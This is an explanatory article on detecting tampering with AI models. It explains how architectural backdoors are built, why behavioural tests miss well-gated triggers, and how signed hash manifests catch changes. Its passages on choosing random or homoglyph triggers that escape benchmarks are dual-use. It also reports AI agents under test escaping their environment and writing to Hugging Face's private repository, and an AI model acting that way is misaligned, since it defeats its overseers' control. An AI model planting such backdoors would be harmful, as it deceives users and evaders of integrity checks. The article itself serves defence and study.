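# Detecting unauthorised changes to an AI model's architecture and weights

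## What counts as modifying a model, and who can do it

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes much more from numbers it acquired in training than from rules a programmer wrote. As organisations test, approve and deploy a model, people copy it between machines and often convert it to another format. Anyone who can write to one of those copies can edit it. The edited model may still answer almost every request as before, so the people who approved the original have no obvious reason to check it again. Detecting such edits draws on software security, where engineers have long checked that a file is the one they meant to install, and on neural network research, because a change in behaviour need not appear in a readable line of code.

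A toy spam filter illustrates the parts of a model. Its two inputs are the number of links in an email and the number of earlier messages from the sender to the recipient. Two intermediate units each multiply these inputs by fixed numbers, add the products and replace any negative sum with zero. The first unit multiplies the links by 2 and the earlier messages by −1; the second uses −1 and 1. The last step multiplies the first unit's output by 1 and the second's by −1, then adds the results to get a score. A score above zero means spam. For an email with three links and one earlier message, the first unit outputs 2×3 − 1 = 5. The second unit's sum is −3 + 1 = −2, so it outputs zero. The score is 5, and the filter blocks the email.

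The six multipliers are the filter's *weights*. A real model learns its weights in training, may have billions of them, and stores them in arrays called tensors. The *architecture* is the set of operations in the calculation (multiply, add, cut off at zero) and the way they connect. A *computational graph* is the architecture written out as a network of operations with data passing between them. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common file format for such graphs. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes it as an open standard for moving models between frameworks and devices. People download and load a model as a bundle called the *model artefact*. Besides the weights and the graph (or the code that builds it), the bundle can hold a configuration file, a tokeniser that cuts text into units, templates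 that lay out a conversation in the expected form, and adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights.

Suppose someone changes the filter's first weight from 2 to 0. The first unit now gives zero, the score drops to zero, and the email gets through, but the architecture is unchanged. Someone else might leave all six weights alone and add a second path from the inputs to the score, which does nothing unless the email contains a chosen pattern, and then overrides the result. This is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. An input without the trigger is a *clean input*. This backdoor is an *architectural backdoor* because added operations carry it, and comparing the six weights with the originals would show no difference.

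There are two ways to check the filter. *Behavioural validation* checks its outputs on chosen test emails, and can miss a path that none of those emails activates. An *integrity check* tests whether the filter is the *approved model*, the exact version that the responsible people authorised, without looking at its outputs. The simplest tool for this is a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A hash shows that two files differ, but not where, or whether the difference matters. An inspector needs *white-box access*, meaning the full graph and weights, to find that out. A customer who can only send queries has *black-box access*, so has no file to hash.

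### Three kinds of manipulation

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists direct tampering as technique AML.T0018 in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry, *Manipulate AI Model*, divides the technique into changed weights, changed architecture and embedded malware. In all three, the attacker changes the model once and the change stays.

MITRE's *Poison AI Model* includes changing a model's weights by editing them directly, training on poisoned data, further fine-tuning or otherwise interfering with training. The change can affect a narrow area, such as one category of image or one topic of conversation, or make the model worse overall.

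For architecture, MITRE's *Modify AI Model Architecture* covers adding or removing layers and adding processing steps before or after the model. MITRE names four possible effects:

- the model loses the ability to predict certain classes;
- useless operations raise the cost of computing;
- performance gets worse;
- a second network, designed by the attacker, sits inside the graph and changes the behaviour for some inputs.

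An ordinary benchmark or the server bill has a fair chance of exposing the first three. The injected network is the backdoor case, and it can do more than produce wrong predictions. Servers commonly process several users' requests together in a batch to make full use of the hardware. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built backdoors from a handful of added operations that copy data between positions in the batch. A user who sends the trigger can then read or replace another user's output, while the model otherwise works normally. Küchler and colleagues acknowledge that singling out one victim is difficult because the attacker does not choose who shares the batch.

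Embedded malware has a different target, the computer that loads the model, so the model may still work as expected. MITRE's *Embed Malware* covers malicious code inside model files, such as those in pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file.

Whether a change is in the weights or the architecture affects repair as well as detection. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of an image model with an architectural backdoor and retrained it on clean data. The backdoor still succeeded in 96.2% of attacks, while a comparable backdoor stored in the weights succeeded in less than 2% after the same treatment.

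### Authorised and unauthorised changes

Most changes to models are legitimate. Engineers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. They quantise it, storing the weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster and takes less memory. They convert it to another file format, or merge an adapter into the main weights. All of these changes produce files with new hashes, and quantisation and conversion can also rewrite the graph.

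An *unauthorised modification* is a change to the artefact, or to its copy in memory, that those responsible did not approve. The same kind of edit can be authorised or unauthorised. MITRE lists further fine-tuning as one way to poison a model, but *Model*, its ATLAS entry on models in the supply chain, also gives fine-tuning as the most common use of open models. Similarly, if an inspector finds 40 new operations in a model's graph, they could come from an approved quantisation or from an intruder. To tell which, the inspector needs a record of what the organisation approved. One such record is a *signed manifest*, a list of files and their hashes with a signature that exposes later changes to the list.

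An approved change can still be harmful. Küchler and colleagues analysed 1,680 public ONNX files and found 269 that let information leak between users in the same batch. Nobody had attacked these models. The leak came from a dynamic quantisation operation, which calculates its number range from all the users' data at once.

An attacker who poisons training data acts before the model is approved, so the approved model already contains the unwanted behaviour and every later copy matches it exactly. MITRE ATLAS lists dataset tampering separately, as *Poison Training Data*, although a model trained on that dataset also falls under AML.T0018. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on frontier models, covers both the dataset and the model. It defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, and applies this to the training data and infrastructure as well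 as the weights.

### Where a change can enter

Several people and programs handle a model before it answers a request. An attacker can first tamper with the code that defines the architecture, or with the programming environment around that code. Some teams use software to search for a good architecture automatically, and Childress and colleagues list tampering with this search as one way to obtain a malicious design. After training, an insider can edit or replace the file that holds the weights.

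Next, an export tool writes the model to a format such as ONNX. Childress and colleagues cite forensic scans of models with benign architectures to which a tampered export tool had added dormant operations. A compiler then turns the graph into instructions for a particular chip. ImpNet, a research demonstration that the survey also describes, inserts a backdoor during compilation without changing accuracy on clean inputs. Reviewers can't find this backdoor in the source code because it exists only in the compiled program.

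Other changes happen during distribution. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* describes attackers who upload altered variants of existing open models to public registries (model hubs). MITRE's *AI Artifacts* also warns of unsafe file formats and of scripts and notebooks bundled with a model. Whoever controls the machine running the model can also alter the copy in memory after every file has passed its check. *Attestation*, a signed statement by the hardware about which software and data it has loaded, partly addresses this problem.

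| Point of entry | What a change there alters | What can still match the approved version | Who is in a position to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Operations and connections in the design | The training data | Developers; anyone who can tamper with their tools |
| Weights file | Some of the learned numbers, or the whole file | The code and the graph | Insiders with write access; intruders using their credentials |
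| Export | The graph in the new file | The source code and the original weights | Whoever runs or supplies the converter |
| Compiler | The instructions that the chip executes | The code, the weights and the exported graph | Whoever supplies or tampers with the compiler |
| Model hub | Any file in the published copy | The original publisher's own copy | Uploaders of variants; intruders with a publisher's credentials |
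| Loading code | Commands that run when the model loads | The weights and the graph | Authors of the repository or its scripts |
| Memory | The copy in use | Every file on disk | The hosting provider; intruders who control the machine |

The order of these points limits what any single check can establish. If the export is tampered with, a hash taken afterwards can only verify that the tampered graph hasn't changed since. Similarly, changes the compiler makes can't be detected from a hash taken before compilation alone.

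Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers of frontier models. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, but give terrorist groups less chance of success. Among insiders, they single out executives, who may be able to override security controls. They list misaligned AI agents as a future threat. They don't include criminals seeking money among the main suspects because, they argue, theft and ransomware pay better. Küchler and colleagues add the hosting provider, which can manipulate the models it serves.

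### Confirmed incidents

The best-documented unauthorised change of recent years was to a chatbot's prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of a conversation, and not, as far as anyone has reported, to the model itself. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's statement that the change had circumvented its code review for prompts. The company had blamed a similar change in February, according to The Decoder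 (2025), and has since posted the prompts on GitHub.

If xAI's account is right, a hash of Grok's weights would have matched throughout, even though any user could see that the behaviour had changed. A change in outputs is therefore weak evidence of an edited model until someone has ruled out changes to the prompt and other service settings.

Most confirmed cases of attackers tampering with model files involve malware. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS data, lists embedded malware as "realized" and cites models on the public platform Hugging Face that researchers at ReversingLabs reported in February 2025. The files opened reverse shells, connections that give an outsider control of the computer. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI*, a secondary report, describes a repository that the security firm HiddenLayer found later. It impersonated an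 OpenAI release and hid its malicious code in files alongside the weights. Six other repositories used almost the same loader.

The PromptRiskDB entries for changed architecture and poisoned weights both have only the grade "demonstrated". This fits the 2025 finding by Childress and colleagues that scanners had flagged suspicious graph structures in public models, but no public analysis had shown that any of them could be triggered.

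Hugging Face also had a much larger intrusion in July 2026, which raised the question of whether the intruders had altered the models it hosts. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks and that had escaped their test environment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's container images and published packages as "verified clean". For public models, datasets and hosted applications, it makes the weaker statement that the company found "no evidence of tampering". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the same finding. A later summary of the company's technical timeline, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), lists customer-facing models as "not affected".

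There is no confirmed case of an altered model file here, but the agents got close to the supply chain. According to OpenAI, on 13 July they modified a private source repository at Hugging Face and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request ended without a merge, release or deployment. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed the write access but found no unauthorised commits or branches. Taken literally, the two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the reviewers meant that none remained after the branch was deleted.

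### Which route deserves the most attention

Banerjee and Aarne put poisoned training data first. An outsider can plant text on public websites without breaking into anything, and they cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attacker cannot be sure that the planted text will survive filtering. An insider who poisons the later, private training data is more likely to succeed. Their real-world example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly backdoored through public code repositories. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is not independent confirmation.

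Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits to the weights lower because they think such edits are easy to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with the snapshots that developers save during training. This argument is persuasive for crude damage, but much less so for an edit aimed at one narrow behaviour, which need not change the average error. Childress and colleagues also note that weight backdoors can leave a minimal footprint. Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. They recommend checksums (hashes used to compare files) and signed checkpoints to guard against these swaps.

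Küchler and colleagues see the main risk as coming after the developer has finished the model. They argue that code review at the leading laboratories may deter a rogue employee, but third parties routinely convert models to formats such as ONNX or put fine-tuned versions on public hubs, where most models get little scrutiny. Tampering with one such model is also easier than breaking into shared infrastructure.

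Neither ranking is based on a count of attacks, and the confirmed malware cases on public hubs only partly support Küchler and colleagues, since none involved a changed graph. Much of the disagreement depends on whose position one takes. Banerjee and Aarne consider a frontier developer with saved snapshots and error curves, who would notice a direct edit but not poisoned data. Someone who downloads a converted copy from a stranger usually has none of those records, so they may miss even a clumsy edit to the weights or the graph. They also inherit any poisoning the original developer missed, and comparing the copy with the developer's approved version would not reveal it.

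## Why a changed model can pass its behavioural tests

Even without the original developer's records, someone who downloads a model can run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test inputs with known answers, and compare the score with the published model's. A matching score is a reasonable basis for ruling out clumsy edits but not a backdoor, because a benchmark only measures behaviour on the inputs it contains, and the person who built the backdoor could choose an input that isn't among them to activate it.

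### A detector, a gate and an effect

An architectural backdoor has three parts. The *detector* is a group of operations that takes the model's input and outputs 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The *effect* is a change to the numbers passing through the model, large enough to alter the answer. The *gate* connects the two, usually by multiplying the effect by the detector's output, so that the effect applies only when the trigger is present.

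Let x be the input, and let h be the model's intermediate values at some point in the calculation, a list that is often thousands of numbers long. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, use a backdoor that replaces h with

h' = h + s·T(x)

where T(x) is the detector's output and s is the effect, a fixed list of numbers as long as h.

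In the toy spam filter, h can be the score. Suppose an intruder adds a detector that outputs 1 only when an email has exactly 13 links and its sender has exactly 4 earlier messages, and sets s to −100. The email with three links and one earlier message still scores 5 + (−100)×0 = 5, so the filter blocks it as before. An email with 13 links and 4 earlier messages should score 2×13 − 4 = 22, but it now scores 22 − 100 = −78 and gets through.

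The calculation after the edited point is unchanged, and we can write it as a function g. The approved model outputs g(h) and the changed model outputs g(h + s·T(x)). On a clean input T(x) is 0, so both models output g(h), whatever g is and however large s is. Running more clean tests therefore adds no evidence about the backdoor. A test can reveal it only if the input makes T(x) equal 1.

Real detectors only approximate 0 and 1, but they can come very close. For text that isn't the trigger, the detector that Briglia and colleagues use outputs at most about 2×10⁻²², which is lost to rounding when the model adds it to values of ordinary size.

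The argument also applies to models without added operations. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint from Johns Hopkins University, covers any model whose output depends on a hidden yes-or-no variable, whether that variable is in the weights or the graph. If the variable makes no difference outside a small set of inputs, tests outside that set can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. An architectural backdoor can easily meet this condition because its gate can close almost completely, whereas in a weight backdoor the same learned numbers usually have to serve both the normal task and the hidden one.

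### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

A test set is unlikely to contain a rare backdoor trigger by accident. If p is the probability that one randomly drawn test contains the trigger, the probability that none of n independent tests contains it is (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has a probability of 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%, of never activating the backdoor.

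To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs the probability of missing every time to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. If p is one in a million, n is about three million tests. More generally, Srivastava gives about ln(1/η)/p as the number of tests needed by a tester who accepts a probability η of missing the trigger. A 99% chance of hitting the trigger therefore requires about 4.6/p tests, compared with 3/p for a 95% chance.

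| Chance that one test contains the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.999% | 3 billion |

The same equation, solved for p instead of n, gives the *rule of three*. If p were above about 3/n, n tests would have produced a hit with at least 95% probability, so a tester who has seen none can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a hit, the limit is 3 in 10,000. This result is useful but weaker than "no backdoor found" suggests, because a service that answers a million requests a day from the same mix of inputs could still produce up to 300 triggered answers a day.

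Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the tester recognises every triggered output. A classifier with 80% accuracy already gets about 2,000 of 10,000 test images wrong, so one more error will go unnoticed. If the tester recognises only a fraction c of triggered outputs, the number of tests needed rises to 3/(c·p). A tester who also has the approved model can run both models on each input and compare their outputs, which makes triggered outputs much easier to recognise but no more frequent.

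The rule of three also doesn't cover inputs from outside the test mix. An attacker types the trigger in deliberately, so it appears in that person's requests with probability 1. Test inputs can also differ from real use without an attacker. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, bought by someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

Srivastava calculates how inaccurate an estimate of a model's failure rate can be when a condition is rare in tests but common in use. Suppose that the condition appears in one in a million tests but in every real use, and that it makes a model that otherwise never fails fail every time. Any method of estimating the failure rate in use from 10,000 random tests then has an expected error of at least about 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least one of two models, one safe and one unsafe. This is a worst case,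 in which the tester knows nothing about how people will use the model. A tester who knows about the condition can test the model under it.

### The first architectural backdoor

Küchler and colleagues credit the first architectural backdoor to *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a preprint published in revised form at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. The backdoor targets an image classifier. Partway through, such a network has a pooling step that shrinks the intermediate data to a fixed size. The attack replaces this step with one that also receives the original image through an added connection. A detector on that connection outputs roughly zero for ordinary images and a large number when a small checkerboard patch is present. The network adds this number to the pooled values, so the detector's output itself disturbs the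 final answer.

The connection has to start at the original image because, after several learned layers, the checkerboard's appearance would depend on the weights, and the attacker wants the backdoor to work whatever the weights are. The detector contains no learned weights for the same reason.

The first version of the backdoor reacted to a plain white patch. Ordinary photographs contain white patches too, so it sometimes fired on clean images. This lowered clean accuracy and meant the rest of the network could learn to cancel the disturbance during training. The checkerboard version fires by accident much less often. An attacker therefore needs T(x) to be close to 0 on clean inputs, both to pass testing and to make sure the backdoor survives later training.

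The main comparison used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with two that are stored in the weights: BadNets, which poisons the training data, and Handcrafted, which edits the weights of a trained network. For each attack, they trained 50 networks and, as a real attacker could, kept the one with the strongest effect among those with at least 75% clean accuracy. The accuracies below are therefore best cases, not averages. The last two columns come from separate experiments on later training.

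| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor after fine-tuning | Backdoor after retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.4% | 77.8% | None | None |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | Fades gradually | Gone |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the new data | Gone |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remains | Remains |

With ten classes, random guessing would achieve 10%. A tester with only clean images would see 80.2%, which is 1.2 points below the unattacked network and ordinary for this kind of model. The gap is consistent with the argument about T(x) = 0, because Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained the two networks separately and their detector's output on a clean photograph is close to zero rather than exactly zero.

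In the fine-tuning experiment, the attacker published a classifier for German traffic signs and the user adapted it to Belgian ones. In the retraining experiment, the user kept only the architecture and trained new weights on photographs of 12 celebrities. Bober-Irizar and colleagues repeated this 50 times. Both weight backdoors disappeared. With the architectural backdoor, however, the trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing, and one retrained network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith.

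The user in that experiment had trained every weight and could have run every validation test personally, but the backdoor was still there. It lowered clean accuracy by an amount that Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe as modest. In one of their examples, the retrained network labelled a photograph of Jim Parsons with 37% confidence, against 91% for the unattacked network. A user who didn't know what the architecture could achieve without the backdoor would probably put this down to a difficult dataset.

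The experiment has limits as evidence about real attacks. Küchler and colleagues call these first backdoors relatively weak because they worked only with checkerboard triggers in small vision networks, and credit later work with extending the method to arbitrary triggers. The main design also caused errors without controlling which ones. The 2023 version adds a variant that forced one chosen class in every triggered test, even after retraining, but it needs an oddly shaped output layer that a reviewer could spot more easily.

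### Results on vision-language models

In July 2026 Briglia and colleagues applied the idea to vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. They added a gated vector at an intermediate layer of published models without changing the learned weights, and used a word or character in the text as the trigger. An input without the trigger therefore goes through the same calculation as in the unmodified model, so accuracy on such inputs should be identical.

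Briglia and colleagues tried to produce three behaviours in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, two models that answer questions about images. The behaviours were refusing harmless requests, judging harmful images to be harmless, and identifying other cars as BMWs. Attack success is the share of triggered inputs that produced the intended behaviour.

| Effect | Test data | Attack success, LLaVA | Attack success, Qwen3-VL | Clean accuracy, both models |
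|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | FineVision, 20,559 image and instruction pairs | 98.7% | 100% | Unchanged |
| Refusal | TextVQA, 5,730 pairs | 99.8% | 100% | Unchanged |
| Harmful image judged harmless | VHD11K, 9,000 images | 100% | 100% | Unchanged |
| Harmful image judged harmless | HOD, 10,631 images | 100% | 100% | Unchanged |
| Wrong brand | Stanford Cars, 7,517 photographs | 99.8% | 99.1% | Unchanged |

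The scoring was fairly crude. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and as a wrong safety judgement if it began with "No". With success rates this close to 100%, a few miscounted answers would hardly matter.

The choice of trigger is a bigger weakness. For refusal and for the harmful images, Briglia and colleagues used the word "image" as the trigger and inserted it into every test question. People who ask about pictures often use that word. If 1 in 100 questions in an ordinary test set contained it, about 300 questions would give a 95% chance of including it at least once, and a refusal to describe a harmless photograph is easy to notice. Clean accuracy stays "unchanged" only if the clean questions avoid the word. These results are good evidence that the gate works, but not that this backdoor would pass a normal evaluation.

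The experiments on image generators used a trigger that is much harder to enter by accident. Briglia and colleagues replaced the "o" in "of" with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical on screen. This trigger made the generators add nudity or violence to images generated from harmless prompts. The task has no accuracy score, so the measure is the share of images containing the unwanted content, with and without the trigger. InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, judged the images and found violence in fewer than 1% of those generated without the trigger, for every generator and dataset.

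| Generator | Prompts | Nudity, without → with the trigger | Violence, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | MMA-Diffusion | 2.4% → 68.0% | 78.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Ring-a-Bell | 22.7% → 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | COCO | 0.3% → 19.3% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | VISU | 0.4% → 19.6% | 29.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | MMA-Diffusion | 7.8% → 71.9% | 87.5% |
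| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Ring-a-Bell | 18.2% → 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | COCO | 0.6% → 46.9% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | VISU | 0.7% → 48.1% | 76.8% |
| FLUX-1 | MMA-Diffusion | 7.8% → 95.7% | 99.6% |
| FLUX-1 | Ring-a-Bell | 13.6% → 75.0% | 95.5% |
| FLUX-1 | COCO | 0.8% → 90.5% | 91.4% |
| FLUX-1 | VISU | 0.6% → 90.1% | 89.4% |

The Ring-a-Bell figures come from only 44 prompts, so one image moves them by more than two percentage points. COCO, with 10,481 prompts, provides the firmest comparison, and the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded in only a fifth to a quarter of cases there. The backdoor is less reliable here than in question answering, but someone testing without the trigger is no more likely to detect it than a backdoor that works every time.

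A last experiment used BLIP, a model that finds images matching a text query, with "male" or "female" as the trigger word. At the setting that Briglia and colleagues preferred, the share of top results showing women rose from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share of queries for which the correct image came first fell from 34.8% to 11.7%. The attack in the other direction raised the share of men from 30.8% to 75.9%, while correct first results fell from 44.8% to 15.6%. A tester who scored the queries containing these words separately would see the large drop in accuracy.

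### What ordinary tests do catch

Behavioural validation works well when the damage appears on inputs that the tester already has. If an edit removes a classifier's ability to predict one class, accuracy on that class drops to zero, but the drop can be hard to see in the overall average. If classes are equally common and accuracy is 80%, losing one class out of ten lowers the average by about 8 points, while losing one out of 1,000 lowers it by less than a tenth of a point. The tester should check accuracy on each class separately.

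General degradation lowers the average score, and a large enough test set can detect this. At 80% accuracy, chance variation between samples of 10,000 tests is about 0.4 percentage points (one standard error), so the Handcrafted backdoor's drop from 81.4% to 77.0% would be easy to detect. With 200 tests, chance variation is about 2.8 points, and the same drop could be due to chance. The tester also needs an expected score to compare against, which in practice means having the approved model's results on the same tests.

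Effects that are always on are the easiest to find. In the notation above, T(x) is 1 for every input, so the first relevant test detects the change. The changed prompt that made Grok bring up South Africa was close to this case, and users noticed it without any benchmark. However, the tests must measure what has changed. A model that leaks data between users in the same batch can still get full marks on a benchmark that scores each answer separately.

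A change can add a lot of computation without altering any of the model's answers. If the model discards the results of the added operations, every accuracy test will come out the same. Testers can detect the extra computation by counting the model's operations and measuring its latency, the time it takes to respond. Both are easy to record during validation, as long as the tester uses the same hardware and settings each time.

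Latency measurements are of little use for detecting a small backdoor. Adding a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 additions, while a model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. The backdoor therefore increases the computation by about one part in four million, which normal variation in server load would hide. An exact count of operations would still differ slightly, but an approved conversion can also change the count.

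### Would more varied tests be enough?

A larger and more varied set of tests than those above would contain more possible triggers, and a red team (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) could search for others. How much these measures help depends on the kind of trigger.

Testers are much more likely to activate a backdoor when its trigger is an ordinary word, such as "image", or an ordinary thing. *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers*, a workshop paper, describes a backdoor in a vision-language model that activates when a chosen visual concept, which can be abstract, is present. A narrow benchmark may not contain the concept, but a broad collection of photographs will probably contain it many times. The difficulty is then recognising that the backdoor has activated. If the effect appears only in pictures of one kind, the tester has to break the results down by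 picture content, and there are a great many ways to do that.

Testing can also expose triggers that are small patches in an image, if the tests involve more than extra photographs. Bober-Irizar and colleagues concede that two existing black-box defences, Februus and SentiNet, would probably defeat their own checkerboard trigger because it is a local patch. They add that an attacker could instead use a trigger spread over the whole image.

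Adding more English prompts of the usual kind wouldn't help testers find the Cyrillic letter, because such prompts hardly ever contain it inside an English word. A systematic search would help, because the detector in that experiment reacts to a single token (one of the tokeniser's units) anywhere in the prompt, and a model has a limited number of tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a tester could try each token in its own prompt, or put a hundred in each prompt and need only 1,500 prompts. This would take an afternoon, although the prompts must also give the effect a chance to show. For example, a false BMW can show only when there is a picture of a car.

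The same search becomes impractical when the trigger is a combination of tokens. That vocabulary allows 22.5 billion ordered pairs and about 3.4 quadrillion ordered triples. An attacker can easily remember a three-token trigger, but trying every triple at a thousand tests per second would take more than 100,000 years.

A skilled red team normally works from partial successes rather than random combinations, adjusting a prompt that almost got a forbidden answer until it does. This doesn't work on a well-gated backdoor, because a prompt that nearly matches the trigger shows no more sign of the backdoor than any other clean input. For triggers placed at random, Srivastava proves that n queries hit the trigger with probability at most n·p, even if the tester chooses each query in light of all earlier answers. For 10,000 queries and a p of one in a million, that is at most 1%.

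People choose triggers that mean something to them or are easy to type, so a red team that guesses well can beat Srivastava's limit. But an attacker who expects this can use a random string, and can also run the public benchmarks beforehand and discard any trigger that appears in them. Keeping some tests private is worthwhile because the attacker can't check triggers against them in advance, but finding a long random password takes just as many attempts with private tests as with public ones.

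## Recording the approved model with hashes and signatures

An integrity check doesn't need the trigger, so it detects a backdoor with a long random password as easily as a deleted layer. But somebody has to record what the approved files were, and do it before an intruder can reach them. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every file that can affect how the model behaves.
2. Calculate a cryptographic hash of each file and write it next to the file's name. This list is the manifest.
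3. Sign the manifest.
4. Keep the signing key and a copy of the signed manifest where nobody who can write to the model's files can change them.
5. Before each load, check the signature, hash the files again and compare. Refuse to load the model if any file is different, missing or additional.

An authorised fine-tune or format conversion creates a new approved model, which needs its own manifest.

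### Listing and hashing the files

The list has to cover the whole artefact, including small files that are easy to forget, not only the weights and the graph. A conversation template may be a few kilobytes of text, but the software applies it to every request. An operator who keeps the model's system prompt in a file can add that file to the list to detect the kind of change that xAI reported for Grok.

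Most signing tools can use SHA-256, a hash function that turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. The function splits the data into 64-byte blocks and processes them in order, combining each block with the result so far, so a change in any block affects every later step.

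An attacker using the best known methods would need to try about 2²⁵⁶ variants of a file, or roughly 10⁷⁷, to alter it without changing its SHA-256 hash. A dishonest supplier has an easier task, because they can vary both a harmless file and a harmful one until any two versions have the same hash. This takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts with SHA-256, which is still infeasible. Researchers have produced pairs of files with the same hash for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a manifest shouldn't rely on either.

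### A worked manifest

Suppose a small language model has six files and, after approval, an intruder changes one number in one tensor in the second weights file. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four digits.

| File | Contents | Hash in the manifest | Hash before loading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model.onnx | Graph | 4c1e | 4c1e | Match |
| weights-1.bin | First half of the weights | a07b | a07b | Match |
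| weights-2.bin | Second half of the weights | 91d3 | 5fe8 | Altered |
| config.json | Settings | d260 | d260 | Match |
| tokenizer.json | Tokeniser | 38fa | 38fa | Match |
| template.txt | Conversation template | e915 | e915 | Match |

The intruder can keep the altered file's name, size and date the same, but its hash no longer matches the recorded one. The verifier (the program that compares the hashes) therefore does not load the model, even though five of the six files are intact.

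A verifier that checks only the files on the list would miss an extra file. That file could be an adapter, which some loading software applies automatically when it finds one in the model's folder. A missing file also matters, because the software may use a default template or setting that nobody approved. The verifier should therefore compare the file names in the folder with those on the list before it compares any hashes.

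Verification tools can skip some files. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files, but its verification command ignores the files that Git uses for version control. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the signing library now has an option to ignore any file in the folder that is not listed in the manifest. This is convenient for a folder that collects logs, but it means that verification no longer detects an added adapter or script.

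The developer ralphbean (2025) proposed that the library leave certain files of signed claims out of a model's signature by default, so that people could add claims about the model later without invalidating the original signature. An exception like this is safe as long as the loading software never reads the excluded files as part of the model. Someone reviewing another team's check should ask for the list of excluded files as well as the result.

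### Finding the altered part

The failed check above identifies a file, which in a large model may hold many gigabytes of weights. One way to narrow this down is to record a hash for every tensor as well as every file. Another is a *Merkle tree*. Software cuts the data into blocks and hashes each one, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four blocks A, B, C and D, with H as the hash function:

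root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

If an intruder alters C, three hashes change: the hash of C, the hash of the pair C and D, and the root. The hashes in the A and B half stay the same. An inspector who has kept the original tree compares the roots, then the two halves, then the two blocks in the half that differs. Each step halves the number of blocks left to search, so finding one altered block among a million takes about 20 steps.

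A tree also reduces the work after an authorised update, because the software only has to recalculate the hashes between the changed block and the root. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system for checking models on graphics processors (GPUs), offers a separate hash for each layer alongside the one for the whole model. If a team says it fine-tuned only the last few layers, an auditor can use the layer hashes to confirm that the others haven't changed.

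### Signing the manifest

Hashes alone wouldn't stop the intruder in the worked example, who could replace 91d3 with 5fe8 in the manifest and pass the check. A *digital signature* prevents this. The signer makes signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with the related public key.

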